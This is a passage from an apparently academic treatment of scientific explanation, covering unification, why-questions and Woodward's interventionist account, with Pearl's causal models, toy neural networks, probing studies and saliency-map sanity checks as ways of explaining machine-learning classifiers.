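### Explanation as unification

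In 1974 Michael Friedman, and later Philip Kitcher, tried to account for explanation without relying on a prior notion of cause. They held that science explains by unifying, as Newton did when he accounted for falling bodies and orbiting planets with the same laws. Kitcher's version compares whole sets of arguments. An argument pattern is a template for deductions, with instructions for filling in its blanks. The best set yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, with the tightest restrictions on what may go in the blanks. A deduction explains if it follows a pattern in that set.

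Kitcher applies this to the flagpole by pointing out that we already have a pattern that derives the sizes of things, including poles, mountains and animals, from how they came about and what has happened to them since. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us one more pattern but no new conclusions. Replacing the old pattern with the new one would lose conclusions, because many objects have no shadow from which we could work out all their dimensions. The same presumably applies to barometers, since storms also occur where nobody has one. In Jones's case, a pattern that mentions pills is less unifying than one that also covers the men who don't take them.

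Unification does not seem to always give the right direction of explanation. Newtonian mechanics lets us deduce the planets' future state from their present state, and their present state from their future state. Both sets of deductions use the same laws and the same kinds of premises, so they are equally unified. But we ordinarily think that the present state explains the future state and not the reverse. A unificationist could reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction of explanation. Kitcher cannot easily say this, because he claims that our ordinary causal judgments come from our attempts to unify.

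### Why-questions

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), van Fraassen tells a story about a guest at tea on a terrace who asks why a tower must have such a long shadow. His host explains it in the usual way, by the tower's height and the sun's position. A maid later tells the guest that the tower's builder wanted its shadow to reach the terrace where he had declared his love to a woman he afterwards killed, so the tower had to be that tall. In this setting, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower.

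Van Fraassen concludes that whether something is an explanation depends on the question someone is asking. A why-question has a *topic*, say that this electrical conductor is warped. It has a *contrast class*, the alternatives the person has in mind, such as that another conductor is warped instead, or that this one is still straight. It also has a *relevance relation*, which fixes the kind of answer wanted. An engineer might want to know what bent the conductor, or what purpose the bend serves in the power station. A good answer must be true, favour the topic over the alternatives, and compare well with other answers. The pills do not explain why Jones is not pregnant, because they do nothing to favour that outcome over the alternative. The barometer reading is a worse answer than the pressure, which screens it off. The shadow does not usually explain the pole, because people who ask usually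 want causes.

The story does not quite prove its point, because the builder's *wish* for a long shadow explains the height, and he had that wish before the tower existed. Kitcher and Salmon objected more broadly that if the context can supply any relevance relation, then anything can explain anything. A believer in astrology could ask why someone died on a certain day, specify planetary influence as the relevance relation, and receive a list of planetary positions as a correct explanation.

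Van Fraassen can answer that a *scientific* explanation has to draw on accepted science, which excludes astrology. But then accepted science determines which relations are relevant, and his critics wanted to know what makes them relevant. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that a theory of explanation is thoroughly pragmatic only if it contains a contextual element that remains even after the context is made explicit. The contrast class does not seem to be such an element, because once the engineer has said which contrast she means, whether an answer is correct need not depend on her any further.

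### One decision by a classifier

Erasmus and colleagues apply the accounts to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images. A deductive explanation of why it labelled a particular image "dense" would list every weight and connection, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the label goes to the most probable class, and would derive the label from these. A standard network of this design has roughly 11 million weights, so the example here uses a much smaller, invented network.

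Suppose that a network receives only two numbers, the share of the image that is white (*w*) and the share that is dark (*d*). It has two neurons between its inputs and its outputs, with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂. The deduction runs as follows:

L₁: *h*₁ = max(0, 2*w* − *d*)

L₂: *h*₂ = max(0, *d* − *w*)

L₃: score for "dense" = *h*₁ − *h*₂

L₄: score for "not dense" = 0.5*h*₁ + *h*₂

L₅: the network gives the label with the higher score

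C: *w* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4

From these, *h*₁ = 0.6 and *h*₂ = 0, so the scores are 0.6 and 0.3.

Therefore E: the label is "dense"

If we count the first five lines as laws, this is a perfect deductive-nomological explanation, but it is unclear who would want it. The patient may want to know what in the image indicates dense tissue. A radiologist may want to know whether a slightly darker image would have received the same label, and a developer may want to know why training produced these weights. They could all check the arithmetic without learning any of this.

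Algebra can answer the radiologist's question here, though nobody could do it by hand for 11 million weights. For images with some white or dark area, the label is "dense" exactly when *w* is greater than five-sixths of *d*. With *d* at 0.4, the white share could therefore fall from 0.5 to just over 0.33 without changing the label.

The old counterexamples also have analogues in the network. From L₃ and L₄, the two scores entail that *h*₁ is 0.6 and *h*₂ is 0. With *d* = 0.4, L₁ then entails that *w* is 0.5. So we can deduce how white the mammogram is from its scores, but the scores do not explain the whiteness. When *h*₂ is 0, the score for "dense" is always twice the score for "not dense", so we can also deduce the first from the second. But neither score produces the other, since both come from *h*₁, just as the storm and the barometer reading both come from the pressure. The full list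 of weights also includes the ones that multiply *h*₂ in L₃ and L₄. Because *h*₂ is 0, these weights could have had any value without changing the scores for this image, much as Jones could have skipped his pills and still not become pregnant.

Erasmus and colleagues know that the deductive model has such problems. They claim that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation. If a law L and some observations entail an outcome, we can replace L with a hundred laws that jointly entail L, and the outcome still follows. Likewise, a longer chain of causal processes is still a chain of causal processes. So a network's complexity cannot make its outputs unexplainable, though it can make the explanation harder to understand and may also make it a bad one. They think that people who complain that accurate networks are unexplainable have confused explanation with understanding.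 Understanding requires both an explanation and some grasp of it, and that grasp varies from person to person. An engineer and a patient may have the same explanation, but only the engineer may understand it.

On this view, people need *interpretation*, which turns an explanation into one that its user understands better. The five-sixths rule would be an interpretation of the deduction above. Researchers can also restrict an explanation to inputs near a single image, or approximate the network with something simpler, often a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a label. But a tree that closely copies a useful network tends to be very large, and may then be no easier to understand than the network.

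This argument shows that complexity does not destroy explanations, but not that the list of weights was a good explanation to begin with, or an explanation at all. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that fitting the deductive-nomological form is weak evidence of a good explanation, because philosophers already know of deductions that have that form and explain badly. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that their deduction runs from causes to effects, unlike the deduction of a pole's height from its shadow. But that reply relies on causal direction, which the deductive model does not include.

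Räz also disagrees with Erasmus and colleagues about understanding. They think an explanation can be sound even if we fail to understand it. He thinks an explanation has to be something that people can grasp, at least in principle and with training, and has to be true to the facts to some extent. The complete history of a network's output would be true, but he says it would not be an explanation, because it is too large for anyone to take in. Leaving things out makes it easier to grasp but usually less accurate.

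### Páez's reply

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making models' outputs intelligible. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that it is either trivial or false to say that networks already have explanations. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever actually produced an output, known or unknown, and false if the word means that someone can always state truthfully what produced it.

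Some of Páez's reasons for the second half are stronger than others. He argues that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many different settings would fit the training data about equally well. The premise is true, but it shows only that the *data* do not determine the weights. Someone who has the network's file can read them. The argument does apply to a patient or a hospital without access to the file, but only because they lack information, not because no explanation is possible. Páez also says that even if we could see all the weights, we could not relate them to features of the image, since the effect of each input depends on the values of the others. Erasmus and colleagues could accept this but reply that it concerns understanding.

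His objection about laws is harder to answer. Hempel required laws to be general and said that a list of particular facts could not be one. That this network has a weight of 2 in a certain place is a particular fact about one artefact, and a description of the whole network consists of millions of such facts. We could count the weights among the conditions and keep as laws only the general rules for how such a network computes, but those rules are arithmetic and engineering specifications, not laws of nature in any usual sense. However, L₁ holds for every image the small network could be given, and we can use it to work out what *h*₁ would have been if the image had been different. The school-board generalisation gives no comparable information about who would have been bald. Perhaps a generalisation can help to explain without being a law, as some philosophers conclude from Mendel's rule.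 If so, the explanation of the label could stand, but Hempel's model would be wrong to require laws.

The inductive-statistical model works less well. If 87 per cent of a classifier's labels agree with those of experts, we may expect its next label to agree too, but the agreement rate doesn't explain how the classifier arrived at that label. Erasmus and colleagues instead use the model to explain the classifier's overall accuracy from its training procedure and data. Páez replies that they never say how details about training could serve as statistical laws, and that Hempel meant the model to explain individual events.

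Páez also rejects applying Salmon's causal account to neural networks, along with a similar proposal based on the new mechanists' idea of explaining something by its parts and their activities. He says that talk of causes in a network is only an analogy, because the signals passing between its neurons are numbers and not physical marks. The hardware is physical, but different runs of a program may use different physical elements of the computer. This seems to go too far, because a network running on a computer is a physical process, and changing one of its stored weights may change the output. His argument does show that tracing the electronics would be as unhelpful as tracing the molecules of a gas. It would obscure the fact that any image with the same *w* and *d* gets the same label.

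Páez would give up on "explanation" in this field and aim directly at understanding, which he thinks we should judge by what people can do. Someone who understands a system can say what would happen if things were different, and can use it, repair it or get around it. Researchers can test for these abilities. In one study he describes, Alqaraawi and colleagues showed people maps of the image regions that had most affected a network's output. The maps gave "very limited help" in predicting its output for new images. In another, van der Waa and colleagues found that people who saw only examples of how a system's advice would have changed did no better than people who saw no explanation. People who saw rules got better at identifying the factor that had decided the system's advice, but not at predicting its advice in new situations.

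These results suggest that people can receive something called an explanation and still be unable to predict what the system will do. They do not show that explanations don't need to be true. Páez accepts simplified models that are only "true enough", and such a model could help someone predict the usual cases while giving the wrong reason for them, just as a barometer reading predicts storms but does not cause them. His test would detect the wrong reason only if it included cases where the barometer and the pressure disagree, for instance because someone has tampered with the needle.

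Páez finds it odd that Erasmus and colleagues did not use James Woodward's account, which says that an explanation shows how an outcome would change if the factors behind it changed. They decline to use it because they consider it partly pragmatic, since Woodward also asks whether an explanation is deeper or more satisfying than its rivals. But Woodward's account does not require laws of nature or physical marks, and it is directly relevant to the radiologist's question about a darker image.

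## The interventionist account of explanation

James Woodward, who with Bogen distinguished data from phenomena, thinks that every explanation answers questions like the radiologist's, about what would happen if things were different. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, gives the example of a long straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it. Textbooks treat the wire as many tiny charges, use Coulomb's law to find what each contributes, and add up the contributions. The strength of the field is

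E = λ / (2πε₀*r*)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, *r* is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Hempel would have called this an explanation because it deduces the field from a law. Woodward thinks it explains because anyone who has the formula can also work out how the field would change. Twice the charge would double it, and twice the distance would halve it. The same method of adding up contributions gives the field of a wire bent into a circle, or of a charged sphere. It also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. Jones's birth control pills are irrelevant in the same way.

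Suppose now that a plant's height depends on how much water and fertiliser it gets:

height = *a*₁ × water + *a*₂ × fertiliser + *U*

Here *U* stands for everything else that affects height. Woodward thinks a gardener can use this equation to explain why the plant is as tall as it is, if the equation correctly gives the effect of a little more water. It can do this even though it is not a law and would fail if someone heated the plant to 1,000 degrees.

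Woodward's full definition comes from his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Buijsman (2022) applies it to machine learning in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*. An explanation of why a variable *Y* has the value *y* consists of a generalisation relating changes in another variable *X* to changes in *Y*, and the statement that *X* has the value *x*. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give the value *y* when an intervention sets *X* to *x*. There must also be some intervention that would change *X* to another value, for which the generalisation correctly gives a *different* value of *Y*. Hempel's model has no equivalent of this last requirement.

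### What counts as an intervention

Not every way of changing *X* shows whether *X* causes *Y*. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not bring a storm, even though the storm depends on the reading in the sense that, if the reading had not dropped, there would probably have been no storm. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, describes two cases in which free action is not enough to show causation. An experimenter might check the air pressure and freely choose to set the needle to match it, in which case storms would still follow low readings. Or a doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because being treated encouraged them.

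Woodward therefore defines an intervention by its causal role, whoever or whatever carries it out. An intervention variable *I*, used to test whether *X* causes *Y*, must meet four conditions:

1. *I* causes *X*.
2. For certain values of *I*, *X* depends on *I* alone and no longer on its usual causes.
3. *I* affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*.
4. *I* is statistically independent of any cause of *Y* that acts by a route that does not go through *X*.

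The experimenter who watches the air pressure breaks the fourth condition, and the doctor breaks the third. A natural event could meet all four. Researchers also use "soft" interventions, which do not meet the second condition. For example, they may give people random amounts of money on top of their ordinary income, which changes their income while its usual causes still affect it.

Woodward uses interventions to define several kinds of cause. *X* is a *total* cause of *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. It is a *direct* cause if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while separate interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. A direct cause may not be a total cause, because its effects along different paths can cancel. Suppose that *Z* = 2*X* and *Y* = 6*X* − 3*Z*. If we intervene only on *X*, then *Y* = 6*X* − 6*X* = 0 for every value of *X*, so *X* is not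 a total cause of *Y*. But if we hold *Z* at 0, raising *X* from 0 to 1 raises *Y* from 0 to 6, so *X* is a direct cause.

Geneticists face a similar problem when a backup group of genes takes over from one that has failed. Disabling the original group may leave the organism looking the same, even though that group normally produces the trait. A geneticist can detect the original group's role by disabling the backup first and then varying the original.

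### Invariance and depth

A generalisation is *invariant* in Woodward's sense if it continues to hold when we intervene on the variables in it. Nearly any true statement remains true under some changes. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" stays true when the weather changes, but it is not invariant, because putting a different coin in the pocket does not turn that coin into a dime. "All members of the Greensbury School Board are bald" is not invariant either, because electing someone to the board would not make him bald.

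Invariance, unlike lawhood, is a matter of degree. The plant equation holds for modest changes in water and fertiliser. Coulomb's law holds over a far wider range, but it too breaks down at distances small enough for quantum effects to matter. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that the wider the range of interventions under which a generalisation holds, the deeper the explanations it can give.

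Galileo's law of free fall says that an object dropped near the ground falls 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds, or 19.6 metres in two seconds. This holds for many heights but not on other planets. Newton's laws give

distance = ½ (*GM* / *R*²) *t*²

where *M* and *R* are the mass and radius of the planet and *G* is a constant. On Mars an object would fall about 7.4 metres in two seconds. Galileo's law leaves the planet in the background, while Newton's laws show how the fall depends on it. Hitchcock and Woodward think this is perhaps the most fundamental way in which one explanation can be deeper than another.

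Hitchcock and Woodward value Newton's laws for covering many conditions that the object whose behaviour is being explained might have been in, whereas a unificationist like Kitcher would value them for covering many different objects. Hitchcock and Woodward also want a generalisation to hold throughout some range around the actual values. A wildly oscillating formula could agree with Galileo's law at ten chosen heights and nowhere between them. They think such a formula would explain nothing, even though it would be right about ten interventions.

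Depth can conflict with accuracy. A theory of the physiology of plant growth would let us answer more questions than the equation about water and fertiliser, but it might predict the heights of actual plants less well. The variables in the equation may also be too coarse. If a gardener pours a whole season's water on the plant on the last day, the total is the same but the plant will not be as tall as if it had been watered throughout the season. An equation with a separate variable for each week's water would hold under more interventions.

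### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematical way to represent interventions. A *structural causal model* contains a set of variables and an equation for each:

*X*ᵢ = *F*ᵢ(*Pa*ᵢ, *U*ᵢ)

*Pa*ᵢ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of *X*ᵢ that the model includes, and *U*ᵢ for the influences it leaves out. Unlike an ordinary equality, the equation has a direction, because the right-hand side determines the left-hand side. To represent an intervention that sets *X* to *x*, we replace the equation for *X* with *X* = *x* and leave the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(*X* = *x*).

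In the earlier example of the unreliable barometer, storms came on 20 of 100 days and followed 13 of the barometer's 35 drops. So

P(storm | drop) = 13/35 ≈ 0.37

Suppose that someone instead pushes the needle down on days chosen at random. The equation that made the reading depend on air pressure no longer applies, and storms will come on those days about as often as on any others:

P(storm | do(drop)) = 0.20

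Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. At the level of *association*, we ask what to expect when we observe something, such as a drop in the reading. At the level of *intervention*, we ask what would happen if we changed something. At the level of *counterfactuals*, we ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen.

Even a perfect experiment can leave questions at the third level unanswered. Suppose that in a drug trial, half of the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The trial results fit both possibilities. If Jones took the drug and recovered, he would have recovered without it in the first case but not in the second. Doctors cannot go back and leave him untreated, whereas a researcher can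 usually run a network again on the same input.

### A network with two channels

Consider a network with one input *x*, which is 0 or 1, two neurons with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, and one output *y*:

*h*₁ = *x*

*h*₂ = *x*

*y* = 2*h*₁

The table lists both ordinary runs and two runs with an intervention.

| Run | *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
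| do(*h*₂ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| do(*h*₁ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who only records ordinary runs will find that *h*₂ predicts *y* perfectly. The equations *y* = 2*h*₂ and *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ both fit those runs. Woodward describes the same situation in econometrics, where different systems of equations can imply the same statistics but different effects of an intervention. Setting *h*₂ to 0 leaves *y* at 2, so *y* = 2*h*₂ is not invariant. Setting *h*₁ to 0 makes *y* zero even though *h*₂ is still 1. The second neuron corresponds to the barometer, the output to the storm, and the input to the air pressure that affects both.

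Changing the input would not have revealed this. If the researcher switches *x* from 1 to 0, *h*₂ and *y* fall together, but the switch also affects *y* through *h*₁, which violates Woodward's third condition. The value to which the researcher sets a variable matters too. If *x* is 0, setting *h*₁ to 0 changes nothing, because *h*₁ is already 0. The researcher might conclude that *h*₁ has no effect, but setting it to 1 would make *y* equal 2.

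If the two inputs are equally common, *y* is 2 with probability 1 when we observe that *h*₂ is 1, but with probability 0.5 when we set *h*₂ to 1. When we set *h*₁ to 1, *y* is 2 with probability 1. We can also answer a counterfactual question about a particular run. In the run where *x* was 1, *y* would still have been 2 if *h*₂ had been 0.

Anyone could get these answers by reading the three equations. In a large network, a neuron like *h*₂ would probably have small effects on thousands of later neurons, and nobody could tell from the weights alone how much those effects mattered. Researchers therefore change activations and observe the effects, for instance by activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run.

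### Objections to the account

Woodward defines an intervention in causal terms, so his definition cannot explain causation to someone who lacks the concept. He accepts this, but denies that the circularity is vicious. For example, doctors can test whether a drug causes recovery by tossing a coin to decide who gets it. They have to know that the coin determines who takes the drug and does not affect recovery in some other way, but they do not have to know already whether the drug works. The account also has consequences that others reject. It implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, since watering would have kept it alive. On Salmon's view the failure would presumably not count as a cause, because no physical process runs from the absent gardener to the plant.

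In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) argues that the circularity in Woodward's account is vicious if the account is supposed to give the meaning of causal claims. He keeps part of the account as a theory of what people can infer from interventions, and so of how they can test causal claims. He thinks this part helps explain why manipulating things teaches us about causes.

Nancy Cartwright made a related complaint, calling the account "operationalist" because it seems to identify causation with one way of testing for it. Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nobody needs to be able to perform the test. The Moon's gravity causes the tides even though we cannot change it, and perhaps no physical process could change it without also disturbing the tides in some other way. Newton's theory still lets us work out what would happen if the Moon's pull were weaker. Woodward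 also accepts that people can confirm causal claims by observation alone, but on his view these are still claims about what would happen under an intervention.

This is a good answer to Cartwright but a weaker one to Strandin, who could allow impossible interventions and still say that the definition presupposes what it defines. Someone studying a network doesn't much need the definition, because a reliable test of whether *h*₁ or *h*₂ produces the output would be enough.

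The choice of variables causes more trouble in practice. In the model of the small network, *x* is a direct cause of *y* if we leave out *h*₁, but only an indirect cause if we include it. This is harmless as long as everyone knows which variables the model contains. But some variables combine things that have different effects. For example, epidemiologists who ask whether obesity shortens life have to say how people would lose weight, since dieting, exercise and surgery may affect lifespan differently.

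The same thing can happen in the small network. Let *s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. In ordinary runs *s* is 0 or 2, and *y* always equals *s*. If we set *s* to 1 by making *h*₁ 1 and *h*₂ 0, *y* is 2, but if we do the reverse, *y* is 0. The effect of setting *s* to 1 is therefore not defined until someone specifies how to set it. Woodward can reply that once they do, the effect is a fact about the network and not about the researcher. He can also say that *h*₁ is a better variable than *s* because generalisations about it are more invariant. But invariance only helps to compare variables someone has already thought of, and a researcher facing thousands of neurons may not know which combinations to consider.

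Cartwright also doubts *modularity*, the assumption that we can change one causal relationship in a system without changing the others. Pearl's method relies on this assumption when we replace one equation and leave the rest alone. Woodward defends it by arguing that if water and fertiliser affect a plant through separate mechanisms, it should make sense to imagine interfering with only one of them. Cartwright objects in "Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail" that if a single structure is responsible for several relationships, nobody may be able to change just one. Woodward did not claim, however, that real plants have to be modular.

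A network's activations are about as modular as anything could be, because software lets a researcher overwrite *h*₁ and continue the computation with every other equation unchanged. Weights are less modular because a language model uses the same ones for every token. Changing a weight to affect how the model processes "cabinet" will also affect how it processes "keys". A simpler description of the network may not be modular even if the activations are. For example, a researcher may say that one part of a model finds the state and another finds the state's capital, but it may not be possible to change one part without disturbing the other.

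### Is a network the right kind of object?

We can write a network's computational graph, which shows which numbers the network computes from which others, as a structural causal model with a variable for each activation and an equation for each step. Páez objects that talk of causes in a network is only an analogy, and Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues at greater length that networks are abstract mathematical objects. His first reason is that developers define a network mathematically and fit it to data so that it approximates a function. His second is that a network is software, and we think of a program as something that could run on any suitable machine. If a faulty chip gives the wrong output, we say that the computer malfunctioned, not that the program specifies a different output. Buijsman concludes that there are causes in the computer but, strictly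 speaking, none in the network.

He still thinks researchers can use structural causal models. A change to a network can meet Woodward's four conditions if we replace "causes" with "makes a difference to" in them. A researcher can set an activation so that it no longer depends on what usually determines it, check that the change affects the output only through that activation, and leave the rest of the network alone. Emmerson similarly argues that in metaphysics, even non-causal explanations are deeper when their generalisations hold under more interventions.

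One difficulty is that mathematical truths could not have been otherwise. Buijsman draws on a proposal by Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, who evaluate conditionals about mathematics by considering impossible worlds as well as possible ones. Considering a different input does not require impossible worlds. An altered activation is harder to account for, because the three equations that define the small network do not allow *h*₁ to be 0 when *x* is 1, yet a researcher can make it 0 on a computer by overwriting a number.

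A second difficulty is that an equation doesn't show the direction of causation, since *y* = 2*h*₁ can equally be written as *h*₁ = *y*/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* points out that if intervening only meant plugging in a value and calculating, we could calculate the Moon's gravity from the tides and conclude that the tides cause it. Some philosophers reply that only one direction gives a definite answer, because many inputs could produce the same output. Marc Lange objects that this indefiniteness goes away once we describe the situation in enough detail. Some explainability methods support his objection, since they calculate the single *nearest* input that would have changed an output.

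Buijsman's own solution appeals to the order in which programs run. On any computer, the network must process its input before it can produce an output, and overwriting the output does not change the input. This seems right, but it means he disagrees only slightly with the causal view. The order in which a computer carries out instructions is a causal fact about the computer, and he relies on it to account for why we cite inputs to explain outputs.

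It also matters which mathematical object Buijsman has in mind. The small network computes the function *y* = 2*x*, and it would compute the same function if its third equation were *y* = 2*h*₂ or *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. A researcher who asks which neuron produces the output therefore cannot be asking about the function alone. Buijsman can answer that the question is about the algorithm, which is also abstract. But the researcher will normally answer the question by experimenting on a running program, and it seems harmless to call that a causal experiment.

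*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* prefers causal explanations of outputs on other grounds. A mortgage applicant may want to know the program's reasons for refusing her. But giving someone's reasons means showing how the decision seemed good from their point of view, which assumes that they have recognisable concerns and beliefs. The paper argues that black-box models do not meet this condition, and that presenting their outputs as if they did could lead people to rely on them too much.

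Buijsman has a stronger case when no change to a network could alter the result. Suppose that developers want a test for carriers of a disease to flag equal shares of women and men, to catch equal shares of the carriers in each group, and to wrongly flag equal shares of the non-carriers. Let *p* be the proportion of carriers in a group, *t* the proportion of carriers that the test flags, and *f* the proportion of non-carriers that it flags. The share of the whole group that it flags is

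*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

If 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men are carriers, and *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1 for both, the test flags 34 per cent of women and 18 per cent of men. When *p* differs between the groups, the two shares are equal only if *t* equals *f*, and then the test flags carriers no more often than anyone else. Lange's term for this kind of explanation is *explanation by constraint*. Tracing the activations of one such test would not explain this limit, because every useful test faces it.

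### Buijsman's definition for learned models

In his 2022 paper, Buijsman treats the link between a model's inputs and outputs as causal and adapts Woodward's definition to it. Let *b* be the model and *X*₁ the actual input. An explanation of the output *b*(*X*₁) is a generalisation *G* for which

*G*(*X*₁) = *b*(*X*₁) ± ε

*G*(*X*₂) = *b*(*X*₂) ± ε, for at least one input *X*₂ where *b*(*X*₂) ≠ *b*(*X*₁)

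and ε is the largest error we are willing to accept.

Other researchers would count a single contrast as an explanation, such as "if your income had been higher, you would have got the loan". Buijsman thinks the contrast helps only because the applicant guesses a rule from it. Suppose someone throws a ball through a window. The window would not have broken if the Earth had been massive enough, since the ball would have dropped before reaching it, but that explains almost nothing to a person who does not know the laws behind it. Similarly, one classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana" but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. Someone who learns only this cannot tell which other photographs the classifier will mislabel.

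The definition excludes some popular methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, do not show *how* the output would change. A tool called LORE comes closer. In one example, it gives the rule that a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car is refused a loan, and separately states that an income above 900 would have secured it. But a user cannot tell what would happen at 850, because no single rule covers both cases. Buijsman still sees some use in such methods, since a saliency map can show that a classifier meant to detect tanks is relying on the sky instead.

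The full list of a network's weights easily meets the definition, and so would an enormous table of every possible input with its output. If depth depended only on how many what-if questions an explanation answers, these would be the deepest explanations available, since both answer more than any short rule. Buijsman avoids this conclusion by also preferring more abstract variables. If a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card, "the card was red" explains the peck better than "the card was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red too. Similarly, "the picture is mostly yellow" explains the label "banana" better than a list of the specific yellow pixels does.

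However, an explanation can be too abstract. Suppose we call something "stimulating" if it is red, or food, or a tickle on the chin, or an electrical signal to the pigeon's brain. "The pigeon pecked because it met something stimulating" is more abstract than "the pigeon pecked because the card was red", but it seems to be a worse explanation.

Buijsman also counts an explanation as deeper if it is more accurate or applies to more models. Applying to more models is close to generality across different objects, which Hitchcock and Woodward say is the wrong kind of generality for explanatory depth. A rule that holds for many classifiers may be very useful, but it does not necessarily explain any one of them more deeply.

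Hitchcock and Woodward would also want more than one correct contrast, since a rule can be right about two inputs and wrong about everything between them. Abstract variables also bring back the problem with *s*. Replacing a yellow shovel with a blue one may make the picture darker, so to show that yellow matters, a researcher has to change the colour without changing the brightness. Because the definition concerns only inputs and outputs, *G*(*x*) = 2*x* satisfies it perfectly for the two-channel network, whether the output comes through *h*₁ or *h*₂.

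## What can be learned by recording a network without changing it

In the two-channel network, both neurons predict the output perfectly, but only one of them affects it. Recordings alone don't show which one, and the same problem arises with the thousands of neurons in a large language model. Researchers still do much of their work with recordings, and they use several methods to infer from them what a network has learned. They have also applied these methods to untrained networks, and the results raise doubts about such inferences.

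### Probes

To train a probe, a researcher runs a network on many sentences, records one layer's activations for each, and labels each sentence with a property such as the tense of its main verb. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations, and tests it on sentences left out of training. High accuracy on these sentences shows that the activations contain information about tense in a form that this kind of classifier can extract.

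A successful probe does not show that the network needs the information the probe finds, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of sentence pairs, they kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so registering it could not help a network trained on them. They trained a comparison network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both networks with new sentences.

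With one network design, the probe identified tense correctly 82.79 per cent of the time from the network that did not need it for its task, and 82.93 per cent of the time from the comparison network. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. For whether the subject was singular or plural, the corresponding figures were 78.81 and 79.53 per cent. None of the verbs in the probe's test sentences occurred in its training sentences, so it could not have relied on memorising which verbs were past tense.

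Much of the networks' information about tense came from the word vectors they started with, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48 to 61.4 per cent in networks trained on the ordinary task. These networks were simpler than transformers, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

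### Saliency maps

A saliency map starts from one input, usually an image, and a network's score for one label. It gives each pixel a number for how much that pixel matters to the score. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S* / ∂*x*

where *S* is the score and *x* is the input. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

The small mammogram classifier has only two inputs, the white share *w* and the dark share *d*. At *w* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4, the score for "dense" leads the score for "not dense" by 0.3. The gradient of this lead is 1 for *w* and −0.5 for *d*, so a little more white raises the lead and a little more dark lowers it. This partly answers the radiologist's question, but only for small changes. As *w* falls, the lead disappears at 0.33, not at 0.2 as it would if the gradient stayed at 1, because the second neuron becomes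 active once *w* drops below 0.4.

Nobody can check the map of a real photograph this way, and people have often judged maps by whether they look sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests that do not depend on how a map looks. In one, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while working backwards through the network, stayed the same even after every learned weight had been replaced.

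In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. A network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels can memorise those labels, but it can only guess the labels of new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. They also found that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any network, produced pictures much like some of the maps. So a person who sees the outline of a bird in a map may be learning only about the photograph, not the classifier.

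The maps' appearance was misleading in another way. A method called integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image goes from a blank baseline to its actual state. In its maps, the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights. But the signs of the values were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the label might now count against it. The correlation between the signed values before and after fell to about zero almost at once.

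Some saliency methods pass these tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that randomising the weights changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the tests also depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, since it highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for a random network. It may have failed earlier partly because an ordinary photograph of a bird has only one thing to highlight. Even so, someone with an ordinary photograph still cannot tell from the map alone whether it reflects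 what the classifier learned.

### Sparse autoencoders

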